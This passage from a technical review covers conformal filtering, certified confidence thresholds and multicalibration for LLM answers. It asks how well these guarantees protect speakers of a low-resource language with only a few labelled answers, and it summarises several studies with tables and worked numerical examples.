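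*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines scores from several language models with thresholds for each group, and keeps substantially more claims than earlier conformal filters. However, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that stricter targets generally mean fewer claims or an empty response, even when the assistant searches for evidence in several stages.

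Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and the share of those answers that contain no false claims. For the random deletion above, these figures would be 33% and 70%, which would make the failure obvious. They also check whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, since a filtered answer might keep only an introduction.

Multiple-choice systems can similarly avoid giving a specific answer by including almost every option in the set. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two open models with about 7 billion parameters on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Coverage was within 0.6 points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target and type of score, but the sets were not very informative.

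| Model and language | Accuracy | Share of options in the average set, 90% target | Sets with only one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 23% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 5% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 1% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 0.2% |

A randomly chosen set would need to include 90% of the options to reach the same coverage, so Jais's sets in Arabic were almost useless to a doctor or patient. The English and Arabic questions came from different exams, with different subjects and numbers of options, so the results don't show that Arabic itself caused the difference, and Mariya doesn't attribute it to language.

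### Certified thresholds

A conformal filter limits the wrong answers it shows as a share of all answers, including those it withholds. Users care more about the error rate among the answers they see. In Vangala and Navya's experiment with tweets, the classifier was trained without Oromo data. With a pooled threshold, it automatically labeled the sentiment of only 9.3% of Oromo tweets, and 66% of those labels were wrong, about as many as random guessing would produce. Yet these wrong labels made up only about 6% of all Oromo tweets, within the 10% limit.

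To certify a confidence threshold, the developer applies it to the labelled answers, counts the errors among those that pass, and calculates the exact binomial upper bound on their error rate. If the bound is below the limit, the threshold is certified at the stated level of confidence. The required sample sizes are the same as for an unfiltered assistant, but only answers above the threshold count towards them. If half of the answers in L pass, the developer needs about 118 labels to obtain 59 error-free answers above the threshold.

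A Bonferroni correction accounts for testing many thresholds, but it makes each test stricter. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction by starting at the strictest threshold and moving down in a fixed order until one fails. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, so the overall risk of certifying a bad threshold is no greater than the risk in that single test.

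*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) certifies thresholds for a hierarchy of groups, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within subjects, and corrects for the number of groups. In multiple-choice tests, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. In the two main tests, the hierarchical method never exceeded the limit in 500 trials, but the share of questions it answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower.

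The method could hurt L because a group whose own threshold fails certification can still have its answers shown to users under a larger group's threshold. Groups with fewer than 30 labels don't get their own test. With only 20 labels, L would therefore fall under a threshold for, say, all 40 languages, where it would contribute few of the errors. A developer who adapts the method to languages should withhold answers in uncertified languages, or at least state which languages have only the wider guarantee. Even 30 labels would rarely be enough to certify a language. With 40 languages and a 10% limit, each would need at least 64 error-free answers.

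### One threshold in 51 languages

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of certification across languages in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. They tested three commercial systems that return a probability for each option of a fixed question: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. The systems had to identify which of 59 things a user wanted from a voice assistant, such as setting an alarm. In the main study, each system received the same 1,000 requests in 51 languages. A request counted as handled if the top option's probability was at least 0.9, and otherwise went to a person.

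All three systems handled English requests more often than those in any other language. For example, gpt-6-luna handled 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Lower accuracy in the other languages explains only part of this gap. When a system got a request right in both English and another language, it still handled the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. At most 8.2% of handled requests were wrong in any language, so the main harm to speakers of other languages was unnecessary delay. gpt-6-luna sent 32% of all Swahili requests to a person even though its top answer was right, compared with 22% of English requests.

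In a smaller test with gpt-6-luna, Yao and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept errors within 5% on 83 labelled English requests and applied it to every language. On new requests, the error rate exceeded 5% in 12 of the 51 languages and reached 11% in Albanian. Chance could explain a count this high, because a typical language had only about 45 handled requests, so three errors were enough to exceed the limit. Even if every language had a true error rate of 4%, we would expect about 14 of the 51 to have three or more errors. The evidence is clearer on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the English threshold, the error rate exceeded 5% in all 15 languages, ranging from 9% in English to 29% in Turkish.

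When the developer gave each language the lowest threshold that kept its observed errors within 5%, the error rate on new requests in the larger dataset still exceeded 5% about half the time, even with 500 labels. Certification prevents this but needs more data. At 90% confidence, the strictest threshold has to let through at least 45 requests without an error, because a system with a 5% error rate would get 45 in a row right just under 10% of the time (0.95⁴⁵). With a Bonferroni correction for 50 thresholds, the minimum would be 122. With 83 labels per language, no language had more than 26 requests above the strictest threshold, so none could be certified.

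| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

The table shows how often certification succeeded across languages and 200 random samples of the larger dataset. OpenAI's system did worst, probably because it made more errors at high confidence. At a threshold of 0.9, it got 5.1% of the English requests it handled wrong, compared with 3.6% for each of the others. Certification didn't equalize the share of requests handled across languages. With 500 labels, Perplexity Decider handled 78% of English requests and an average of 46% in the other languages, counting failures to certify as zero.

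The 90% confidence applies to each language separately, so a developer claiming that every certified language was safe would need a further Bonferroni correction and more labels.

### Translating questions into English

A developer can also translate each request into English before passing it to the system. When Yao and colleagues did this with gpt-5.4-mini, the average gap on requests that were correct in both languages fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4. The share of Swahili requests that gpt-6-luna handled rose from 36% to 58%, almost the same as in English. But its error rate on handled Swahili requests also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%, so a developer would need to recertify the threshold on translated requests.

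The improvement was smaller when every language had to meet the same 5% error target. English still led the average of the other languages by 6.7 to 13.7 points, compared with 17.3 to 18.9 points before. Khmer had the lowest share of handled requests on all three systems after translation, at 45% to 60%.

Most of these requests were originally written in English, so they might be unusually easy to translate back. About 18% of the translations matched the English original exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters, but the gap still shrank when the researchers excluded these. They also tested requests that native speakers had written in five African languages, and all three systems handled the English translations more often than the originals.

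For a chatbot in L, the developer would also have to translate the answer back into L, which these tests did not require. A translation error could make a true claim false after the filter had approved it. Annotators should therefore label the final version in L that users would read.

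## Conformal methods that borrow across groups

A threshold based only on L's 20 labelled answers protects L's speakers, but it can delete many true claims, and it doesn't use the labels from the other 39 languages. A developer can use those labels without weakening L's guarantee if they affect only how answers are scored. If they also help set the threshold, the guarantee applies to a cluster of languages or to a language drawn at random, rather than to L itself.

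### Using other languages for the score only

Bersson and Hoff developed their conformal method to predict the next observation in a group with few observations. Suppose an evaluator wants to predict how many hallucinated tokens the next answer in some language will contain, and has four labelled answers with 40, 50, 60 and 70 hallucinated tokens.

The evaluator tests each candidate value for the next answer by calculating a centre, which is a weighted average of the candidate, the four labelled values and a prediction from other languages. They reject the candidate if it is further from the centre than all four labelled values are. If the next answer is exchangeable with the labelled ones, each of the five values is equally likely to be the furthest away, so the evaluator rejects the true value one time in five. Coverage is therefore 80%, however accurate the prediction is.

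Bersson and Hoff also found a way to calculate the interval without trying every candidate. Each labelled value y has a partner, the candidate that would be equally far from the centre on the other side:

partner = (a × (w × prediction + sum of labelled values) − y) / (1 − a)

a = 2 / (w + number of labelled values + 1)

Here w is the weight of the prediction, measured in labelled answers. Suppose the average predicted from the other languages is 55 tokens and w is 5. Then a is 0.2, and the partner of 40 is (0.2 × (275 + 220) − 40) / 0.8, or 73.75. The partners of 50, 60 and 70 are 61.25, 48.75 and 36.25. The 80% interval runs from the smallest to the largest of these eight numbers, which is 36.25 to 73.75 tokens.

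| Prediction from other languages | 80% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 to 80 | 50 |
| 55 tokens | 36 to 74 | 38 |
| 35 tokens | 11 to 70 | 59 |

A good prediction makes the interval 25% narrower. A prediction that is 20 tokens too low makes it 18% wider and shifts it down, but coverage is still 80% over repeated samples. A Bayesian interval's coverage could fall to zero in the same situation. The prediction and its weight must come only from other languages. With 20 labels and a 90% target, the interval would run from the second-smallest to the second-largest of 40 numbers.

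The gains are modest and depend on having very few labels. In simulations with three observations and a 75% target, Bersson and Hoff's intervals were 17.6% narrower than direct conformal ones when the prediction was exactly right, and the advantage shrank as the sample grew. They also applied the method to the Minnesota radon survey, in which 46% of counties had five measurements or fewer. For each county, they used soil uranium and results from other counties to build an interval for the radon level in one more home, with coverage of at least two thirds. These intervals were narrower than the direct ones in 68.3% of counties and wider in some others, as expected where the model predicted poorly.

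This method predicts single observations, so it can't replace an interval for L's hallucination rate. If each label only records whether an answer is hallucinated, a 90% prediction for L's next label has to include both possibilities. The same idea is more useful for filtering claims, where the threshold depends on a graded score.

### Training a claim scorer on all languages

Suppose a developer trains a new claim scorer on labelled answers from the other 39 languages, then recalculates the threshold from L's 20 labels. If the new scorer better separates true claims from false ones in L, the filter might keep 60% of L's true claims instead of 40%. If it gives high scores to L's false claims, the threshold will rise and the filter might keep only 10%. In both cases, on average over samples of 20 labels, at least 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claims.

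The second case is a realistic risk. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Huang and colleagues that instruction tuning on high-resource languages made models more confident in low-resource languages without a matching gain in accuracy. A scorer that relied on this confidence could be much less useful in L than elsewhere.

As with a machine judge, the developer must not train the scorer on the labels used to correct it, or choose the scorer that deletes the fewest claims from the answers with those labels. Either would make the threshold too low for new answers. The developer could use 10 of L's labels to adapt the scorer and the other 10 to set the threshold, but a 90% target would then require setting the threshold at the highest of the 10 values.

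Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, simulated this kind of borrowing with 20 observations per group. They moved each group's average towards the other groups' averages before calculating scores, but used only the group's own scores to decide which values to include in its prediction set. Coverage was about 90%, as intended, with or without borrowing. Borrowing consistently made the prediction sets smaller when the variance within groups was 100 times the variance between them, but made little difference when the two were equal.

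A better scorer doesn't make the coverage of one particular threshold more predictable. That still depends on L's 20 labels, and pooling labels in a regression doesn't avoid the problem. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, bounds how far a group's coverage can fall below the target when a regression sets the thresholds. For one group, the main term is proportional to

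√(target × (1 − target) / (total labels × group's share))

If 1% of 2,000 labels come from L, the product in the denominator is 20, the number of labels from L. For a 90% target, the term is then about 6.7 percentage points, before including a constant and a factor that grows with the number of groups. Duchi also proves that this rate is essentially the best possible without further assumptions.

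### Merging similar languages

A developer can obtain a more stable threshold by merging L with languages whose scores are distributed similarly. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, developed this method, called clustered conformal prediction, for image classifiers, where the groups were classes of images. They suggest it could be extended to other kinds of group.

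The method first computes several quantiles of each group's scores, from the median upwards, and clusters groups with similar quantiles. It then uses the remaining labels to set one threshold per cluster. The guarantee applies to the cluster as a whole, so coverage in L can still be well below the target.

Ding and colleagues prove that coverage in each group is at least the target minus ε, where ε is the largest difference between the score distributions of any two groups in the cluster. The difference between two distributions is the largest gap, at any threshold, between their shares of scores below that threshold. L's guarantee would be 85% if ε were 5 percentage points. But L's 20 labels are too few to establish an ε that small, because a standard 95% bound allows the observed score distribution to differ from the true one by about 30 points.

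Clustering worked well on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a single threshold and a 90% target, prediction sets included the right class for 99.2% of flamingos but only 50.8% of water jugs. The table shows the average gap between a class's coverage and 90%, and the average number of classes in a prediction set.

| Threshold | Gap, 20 labels per class | Set size | Gap, 75 labels per class | Set size |
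|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | 5.2 points | 1.9 | 5.2 points | 1.9 |
| One per class | 5.4 points | 23.0 | 2.8 points | 4.2 |
| One per cluster | 3.9 points | 2.7 | 2.8 points | 2.7 |

The result may not hold for 40 languages with 20 labels each. The default settings use more than 90% of the labels for clustering when there are 1,000 classes, but only about 35% when there are 40. L would contribute about 7 labels to clustering, but the method needs at least 9 to assign a language to a cluster. It gives languages with fewer a single threshold calculated from all languages together, so L would usually have no protection of its own.

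### Learning the groups from the scores

The model in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) learns several typical score distributions and represents each case as a mixture of them, instead of assigning it to a single cluster. It converts the case's score to a percentile within that mixture and compares the percentile with one overall threshold. An answer in L could therefore borrow partly from answers in related languages and partly from answers on the same topic, without any information about its language.

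The method guarantees only overall coverage. A group's coverage is at least the target minus the largest difference between its distribution of percentiles and the overall one. This bound is much like the one for clusters. Zhong and colleagues tested the method on four classification datasets, again with a 90% target. The table shows how far a group's coverage was from 90%, on average.

| Dataset | One threshold | Clustered | Stochastic grouping |
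|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated heart and circulatory diagnoses | 14.5 points | 4.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Nursery school admissions | 20.4 points | 12.8 points | 11.8 points |
| Hospital records | 27.1 points | 3.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Breast cancer images | 15.7 points | 10.7 points | 6.2 points |

Stochastic grouping also gave smaller prediction sets than clustering on all four datasets. But the average gap for nursery admissions was still almost 12 points, despite overall coverage of 91.7%. For that dataset, the researchers kept only 10% of one subgroup's data and added errors to the labels to imitate a biased system. L could easily resemble such a subgroup, so this dataset is probably a more relevant test than the hospital records.

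### A random new language

Hierarchical conformal prediction uses labels from existing groups to set a threshold for a group that has none (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023, *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*). Its guarantee requires the groups to be exchangeable with each other, and the observations within each group to be exchangeable too.

Suppose we have labels for 39 languages and want a threshold for a 40th. Each labelled language gets a weight of 1/40, split equally among its labelled answers, so a language with 2,000 labels has no more influence than one with 20. The remaining 1/40 goes to an infinitely high score that stands for the new language. For a 90% target, the threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%. Because the infinite score takes up 2.5% of the weight, the threshold has to cover about 92.3% of the labelled answers, counting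 each language equally.

The 90% is an average over the languages that might have been drawn, so it can hold even if coverage is far lower in a few of them. The average is useful to a company that will add many languages and wants to know how often its filter will work overall, but speakers of L need to know whether L is one of the languages with low coverage.

Dunn and colleagues predicted the reaction times of each of 18 sleep-deprived drivers using data from the other 17. With a 90% target, one method's coverage averaged 95%. Lee and colleagues later showed that this method is closely related to their own. But under one version of the prediction model, several drivers had unusually large errors on all of their tests, so coverage for those drivers could be much lower than the average.

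### Adding a few labels from the new language

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a new group that already has a few labels. Half of these labels adjust the predictions to the group, and the rest help set the threshold. The method also picks another group at random, assumes the new group will eventually have as many labels as that group, and gives each missing label an infinitely high score.

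A test of this used census data to predict the incomes of recent immigrants in parts of California. Each of the 1,000 trials drew 20 areas for reference and one new area, with a 90% target.

| Labels from the new area | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | $523,000 |
| 5 | 97.0% | $316,000 |
| 10 | 96.3% | $248,000 |
| 20 | 93.8% | $175,000 |

With fewer than 20 labels, a method that used only the new area's labels gave infinitely wide intervals, partly because it set aside half of the labels for training. With 20 labels, its intervals averaged $211,000 wide, and the intervals with borrowing were about 17% narrower.

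This coverage is also an average over areas drawn at random. With 39 other languages and the settings from these experiments, L's labels would carry at most 5% of the weight in setting the threshold. Those labels could improve the predictions for L, but an unusual pattern of errors in L would hardly change the threshold.

The guarantee also assumes that the number of labels in a group is unrelated to how its data are distributed. Mallick and colleagues found that moderate violations need not matter much in practice, but the assumption is doubtful for languages, because those with few labels often also have little training text, and the assistant may make different kinds of mistakes in them.

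### Labelled languages are not a random sample

Evaluators usually choose languages in which they can find annotators, questions and reference texts. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) suggests that models' confidence scores behave differently in these languages than in others. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the average gap between LLaMA3's confidence and its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points in English and 23.1 in other languages. On another, the model's probabilities tended to be less accurate in languages with fewer resources, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between resources and error.

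If a threshold gives 92% coverage in the languages with labels but only 75% in those without, more labels from the first group won't reveal the problem. A developer could avoid this problem by choosing languages at random before looking for annotators. They might draw 20 from a list of 100 and pay for labels in all 20, however hard they are to get. Hierarchical conformal prediction would then give a valid guarantee for a language drawn at random from the other 80. A 90% target requires at least 9 labelled languages and a 95% target at least 19, but one labelled answer per language is enough.

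### A language with no labels

If L has no labels, no method can guarantee coverage for L without assumptions about how it relates to other languages. Suppose a filter keeps some claims in L. The labels from the other 39 languages would be the same whether those claims were all true or all false, so without such assumptions the only safe filter is one that deletes every claim in L.

A developer who assumes that L resembles the other languages can state how close the resemblance has to be. If L's score distribution differs from theirs by at most 5 percentage points at every threshold, a threshold with 95% coverage in the other languages has at least 90% coverage in L. If the difference could be more than 10 points, even 100% coverage in the other languages would not guarantee 90% in L.

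The developer can't check this assumption without labels from L, and nine such labels would be enough for a conformal guarantee at a 90% target that doesn't need the assumption.

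## Multicalibration and what it promises small groups

A developer could show every answer in L with the probability that it is correct, instead of filtering answers. Multicalibration aims to make these probabilities accurate in many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a fairness requirement, but allowed a group to be any set of cases that an algorithm can identify efficiently, not just one defined by a sensitive characteristic such as sex. For an assistant, a group could be a language, an age band, a topic or a combination of these.

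### Measuring calibration in a group

Developers usually round stated probabilities to a few values, because otherwise hardly any two answers would have the same probability. The probabilities are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies of correct answers, and multicalibrated if they do so within every named group.

No real system manages this exactly, so researchers measure how far it falls short. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the group's share of the data:

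error for a group = group's share of all answers × average gap within the group

multicalibration error = the largest error for any group

Suppose half of L's answers are given 90% confidence but only 70% of those are correct, and the other half are given 60% confidence but only 50% are correct. The gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the average gap is 15 points. L has 1% of the traffic, so its weighted error is 0.01 × 0.15, or 0.0015. If English has 60% of the traffic and an average gap of 1 point, its weighted error is 0.006, which makes English the worse group by this measure.

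*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) squares each gap before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight, and then multiplies the result by the group's share of the data.

### Correcting the probabilities step by step

The standard algorithm for multicalibration repeats a simple correction, often called a patch:

1. For every combination of a group and a stated probability, calculate the gap between the stated and observed rates.
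2. Square each gap and multiply it by the combination's share of all the labelled answers.
3. For the combination with the largest result, replace the stated probability with the observed rate.
4. Repeat until every group's error is below a chosen limit.

Suppose an assistant has rated each of 1,000 labelled answers 80% likely to be correct. One in ten is in language H, and one in five is to a user over 60.

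| Users | Answers | Correct | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, over 60 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| H, 60 or under | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Other languages, over 60 | 160 | 120 | 75% |
| Other languages, 60 or under | 740 | 618 | 84% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The probabilities are perfectly calibrated overall. But in H, 62 of 100 answers are correct, a gap of 18 points. Weighting the squared gap by the group's share of answers gives 0.1 × 0.18², or 0.0032. Among users over 60, 140 of 200 answers are correct, a gap of 10 points, which gives 0.2 × 0.10², or 0.0020. The algorithm therefore corrects H first, setting the probability for its 100 answers to 62%.

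This treats older and younger speakers of H alike. The 40 answers to older speakers are now marked 62%, but only 50% are correct, so the algorithm lowers that figure to 50%. The younger speakers' answers are still marked 62% when 70% are correct, so H needs another correction. If "all users" also counts as a group and the limit is small enough, three more corrections give each of the four combinations its own observed rate.

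The process has to end because every correction lowers the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes on the labelled answers, and that average can't fall below zero. The first correction lowers it by 0.0032, the value calculated in step 2.

Multicalibration is unnecessary if the groups don't overlap, because a developer can calibrate each group separately (Liu and Wu, 2024, *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*). This is enough for 40 languages if each answer is in only one language. Separate calibration stops working when an answer can belong to several groups, which is why Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, chose multicalibration for a hallucination detector intended for production use.

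A weaker requirement is that the average stated probability in each group matches the group's share of correct answers. A regression can achieve this with one adjustment per group:

log-odds of a correct answer = base value + slope × original score + effect of each group the answer belongs to

This requirement is easier to check with few labels because the check uses all of a group's labels at once. In L, 14 of the 20 labelled answers were correct. If the assistant had marked every answer in L 88% and that probability was accurate, 14 or fewer would be correct only 2.6% of the time. But matching averages can hide errors that cancel out. If half of L's answers are marked 95%, half are marked 75%, and 85% of each half are correct, the average is right even though each stated probability is off by 10 percentage points.

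### Hallucination scores for short answers

Detommaso and colleagues were early to apply multicalibration to hallucinations. They tested four open models on six sets of questions. For the initial score, they asked a model whether an answer was correct and used the probability it gave to the word "True". They grouped the questions in two ways, by clustering similar ones and by having a language model sort them into categories.

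The table shows the average squared error (lower is better) of the resulting probabilities on new questions, with the clusters as groups. MMLU is a collection of exam questions on many subjects.

| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.280 | 0.305 | 0.324 |
| Ordinary calibration, one correction per score range | 0.203 | 0.230 | 0.244 |
| Ordinary calibration, smooth curve | 0.201 | 0.228 | 0.246 |
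| Regression with group effects | 0.198 | 0.224 | 0.243 |
| Standard patching | 0.208 | 0.252 | 0.259 |
| Improved patching | 0.197 | 0.225 | 0.242 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration, which ignores groups. Standard patching did worse than ordinary calibration on all three because it overfitted. Some of its corrections relied on very few labelled answers and didn't carry over to new answers. The improved version corrects wider ranges, such as all answers in a group marked 70% or less, and this change helped most. It also rescales the probabilities in a range instead of shifting them all by the same amount, and it stops when the error on held-out answers no longer falls or when the next correction would apply to too few answers.

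Results for individual subjects were less consistent. Taking the square root of the published errors gives a typical gap for each subject. In law, improved patching reduced the gap from 36 points to 9, but the smooth curve reduced it to 10 without using any groups. In religion, improved patching reduced the gap only from 30 points to 25, while ordinary calibration by score range reduced it to 18. In the "miscellaneous" category, improved patching made the gap slightly larger. Improved patching had the smallest gap of any method in 10 of the 16 subjects, so naming groups usually helped, but the guarantee on the labelled answers did not ensure good calibration on new answers in every subject.

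### Claims in biographies

Liu and Wu applied the same ideas to longer text. They had two open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people, then split the biographies into 200,000 to 300,000 claims per model. They formed 77 groups from characteristics such as sex, nationality and the number of facts about the person in Wikidata, a public database. That number was a rough measure of how much information about the person is available online, much as training-data share is for a language.

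The next table gives typical gaps for Llama, again calculated from the published squared errors. The initial score was the share of repeated biographies that contained the same claim.

| Method | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 57 points | 65 points |
| Ordinary calibration, one correction per score range | 9 points | 28 points |
| Ordinary calibration, smooth curve | 1.5 points | 24 points |
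| Standard patching | 1.9 points | 12 points |
| Regression with group effects | 1.2 points | 8 points |

With the smooth curve, the probabilities looked almost perfect overall but were typically off by 24 points for Europeans and Middle Easterners with few Wikidata facts. Regression with group effects cut this error to 8 points. Part of the original error may have come from the grading, because a language model checked the claims against Wikipedia, where these people may have short articles.

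Liu and Wu also compared conformal filters with and without group information, where the gains were smaller. In one comparison with a 90% target, adding group effects to a regression reduced the average miss from 5.8 to 1.9 points in the five groups that improved most, but increased it from 1.8 to 2.7 points in the five that worsened most.

A conformal filter gets only one value from each biography, whereas calibration can use every claim. This difference mattered when Liu and Wu repeated the tests on 683 people. Group information no longer improved the conformal filters, but it still improved calibration, though much less than before. For Llama, the typical gap in the worst group fell only from 22 points to 19, despite more than 17,000 claims. Some of the remaining gap is probably noise, because a group with 5% of the test biographies contained only about seven people.

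These tests provide little evidence about very small groups because Liu and Wu left out any group with less than 5% of the test data. A language with 1% of the traffic would not have appeared in the results.

### Reasoning groups and multilingual scores

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked for groups more informative than topics. They grouped answers by features of the reasoning that the model Qwen3-8B wrote before answering, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Adding these groups to topic groups reduced the average squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions.

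One of their examples shows that good calibration within a topic can hide errors. Among computer-security answers with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, the average stated probability was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But when the model had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% otherwise. Calibration within L could hide similar errors.

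Fedorova and colleagues also found that reasoning groups alone, with no information about topics, improved calibration within topics. This could help in L if hesitant reasoning predicts errors equally well in every language, because a developer could then learn the correction from thousands of labels in other languages and apply it in L. The developer would still need L's own labels to confirm that the relationship holds there.

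Multilingual research has concentrated on ordinary calibration rather than multicalibration, a limitation that matters less because languages rarely overlap. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier findings that confidence is less well calibrated in languages structurally distant from English, and that labelled examples from several languages partly correct this. *Beyond the Final Layer* looked for the cause inside the models and found that the last layer, which produces the output, gave a poor signal of confidence outside English, while somewhat earlier layers gave a better one. The paper therefore proposes choosing a combination of layers for each language. A better initial confidence score would leave less error to correct with L's few labels.

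### The weight of a small group

Because the formula weights a group's gap by the group's share, a limit on total error can allow a gap of almost any size in a small group. Dividing the limit by the share gives the largest average gap allowed. If the error uses squared gaps, the square root of that result gives the largest typical gap.

| Limit on total error | Average gap allowed, group with 10% of traffic | Average gap allowed, group with 1% | Typical gap allowed if squared, group with 10% | Typical gap allowed if squared, group with 1% |
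|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 points | 100 points | 32 points | 100 points |
| 0.001 | 1 point | 10 points | 10 points | 32 points |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 points | 5 points | 7 points | 22 points |
| 0.000025 | 0.03 points | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | 5 points |

If a language L supplies 1% of answers, it would meet an error limit of 0.01 even if the assistant gave every answer in L 100% confidence and all of them were false. Keeping the average gap between confidence and accuracy in L to 5 points requires a limit of 0.0005, or 0.000025 if the gaps are squared.

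The patching algorithm uses the same weights to decide what to correct. If H in the earlier example had 1% of the answers instead of 10%, its gap of 18 points would count for only 0.0003, and the algorithm would start with users over 60, whose gap was 10 points. With a limit of 0.01, it would never correct H.

This weighting is reasonable for someone who cares about the average user, and it keeps the algorithm from fitting noise in tiny groups. But a developer who reports that an assistant is "multicalibrated across 40 languages, with an error below 0.01" has given speakers of L no guarantee about calibration in their language.

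### How many labels multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* establishes how the number of labels needed grows as the permitted error, ε, shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number grows as 1/ε² for ordinary calibration and for multicalibration with a fixed set of groups. It grows as 1/ε³ for multicalibration if the number of groups may increase as ε shrinks. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many labels at the 1/ε² rate and eight times as many at the 1/ε³ rate.

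The higher rate comes from a deliberately difficult case with roughly 1/ε kinds of question, where the chance of a correct answer rises in small steps from one kind to the next. The groups are chosen so that almost any wrong prediction shows up as an error in at least one of them. A multicalibrated predictor must therefore learn the rate for every kind of question to within about ε, which takes about 1/ε² labels for each kind and 1/ε³ in total. The proof shows that no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer labels in the worst case.

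Calibrating 40 separate languages is much easier than calibrating 40 groups that overlap in every way. For a fixed set of groups, the paper's argument divides the data into every possible combination of memberships. Forty groups that overlapped in every way would produce more than a trillion combinations. If each answer is in one language, there are only 40 combinations, and adding five age bands makes 200. The 1/ε³ result is therefore no reason to think that calibrating 40 languages is impractical.

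The 1/ε² rate can also mislead a developer who treats it as a number of labels. At the ε of 0.0005 that L requires, it gives 4 million. But 100 labels in L are enough to estimate a single rate there with a standard error of at most 5 points, and a random sample of 10,000 answers from all traffic would contain about 100 from L. A developer who samples directly from L needs only those 100. The general formula gives a much larger number here because it doesn't account for how a small share reduces the effect of sampling error as well as the effect of the gap.

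However, those 100 labels would be enough to check only one stated probability. The paper's method for a fixed set of groups gives every answer in the same combination of groups the same probability. Every answer in L might therefore be marked 70%, which is accurate on average but doesn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be correct. Using five different probabilities would take about 500 labels in L for the same precision, because each probability has to be checked separately.

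Calibrating more than one quantity is harder still. A developer might want to state both how many false claims an answer is expected to contain and how far the actual number typically is from that figure. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating two such quantities together takes about 1/ε⁴ labels in the worst case.

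### Removing the weights

The obvious fix for the weighting problem is to report each group's gap without multiplying it by the group's share. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports these unweighted gaps alongside the weighted error, because the weighted error can be small even when a small group is badly calibrated. It then gives the gap for the worst group.

With few labels, the unweighted gap is mostly noise. Suppose L's 20 labels are divided equally among answers marked 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Even if all five probabilities were right, the average observed gap would be about 17 points, because each rate would come from only 4 answers. With 500 labels, it would be about 3 points. The largest gap among 40 such languages would be larger still, so a developer needs to compare it with what chance alone would produce.

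Many researchers set a minimum group size to avoid this noise. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) suggests requiring more than nine cases per group. L would qualify, but estimates from groups that small are still noisy. If 70% of answers are correct, the rate observed in 10 of them has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A minimum based on share of the data excludes far more languages. In the ShareChat conversations described earlier, only English and Japanese would meet Liu and Wu's 5% minimum.

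The improved patching algorithm stops altogether when the next correction would apply to fewer answers than its minimum, so one small group can also prevent later corrections to others. A developer could change the algorithm to skip that correction and continue, but should then list the groups it skipped, because readers may otherwise assume that the guarantee covers every named language.

The original 2017 algorithm also assumed a minimum share. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the number of labels needed for that algorithm's guarantee scales as the minimum share to the power of −1.5, so lowering the minimum from 10% to 1% takes about 32 times as many labels.

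### More weight or more labels

A developer can also give every language equal weight, which raises L's share from 1% to 2.5%. An average gap of 5 points in L then counts as 0.00125 instead of 0.0005, so the algorithm corrects L sooner. But the correction still comes from the same 20 labels, and if it uses only 4 of them, one unlucky answer changes the new probability by 25 points. Shrinking the correction towards the corrections for other languages would make it more stable, but could hide a real problem in L.

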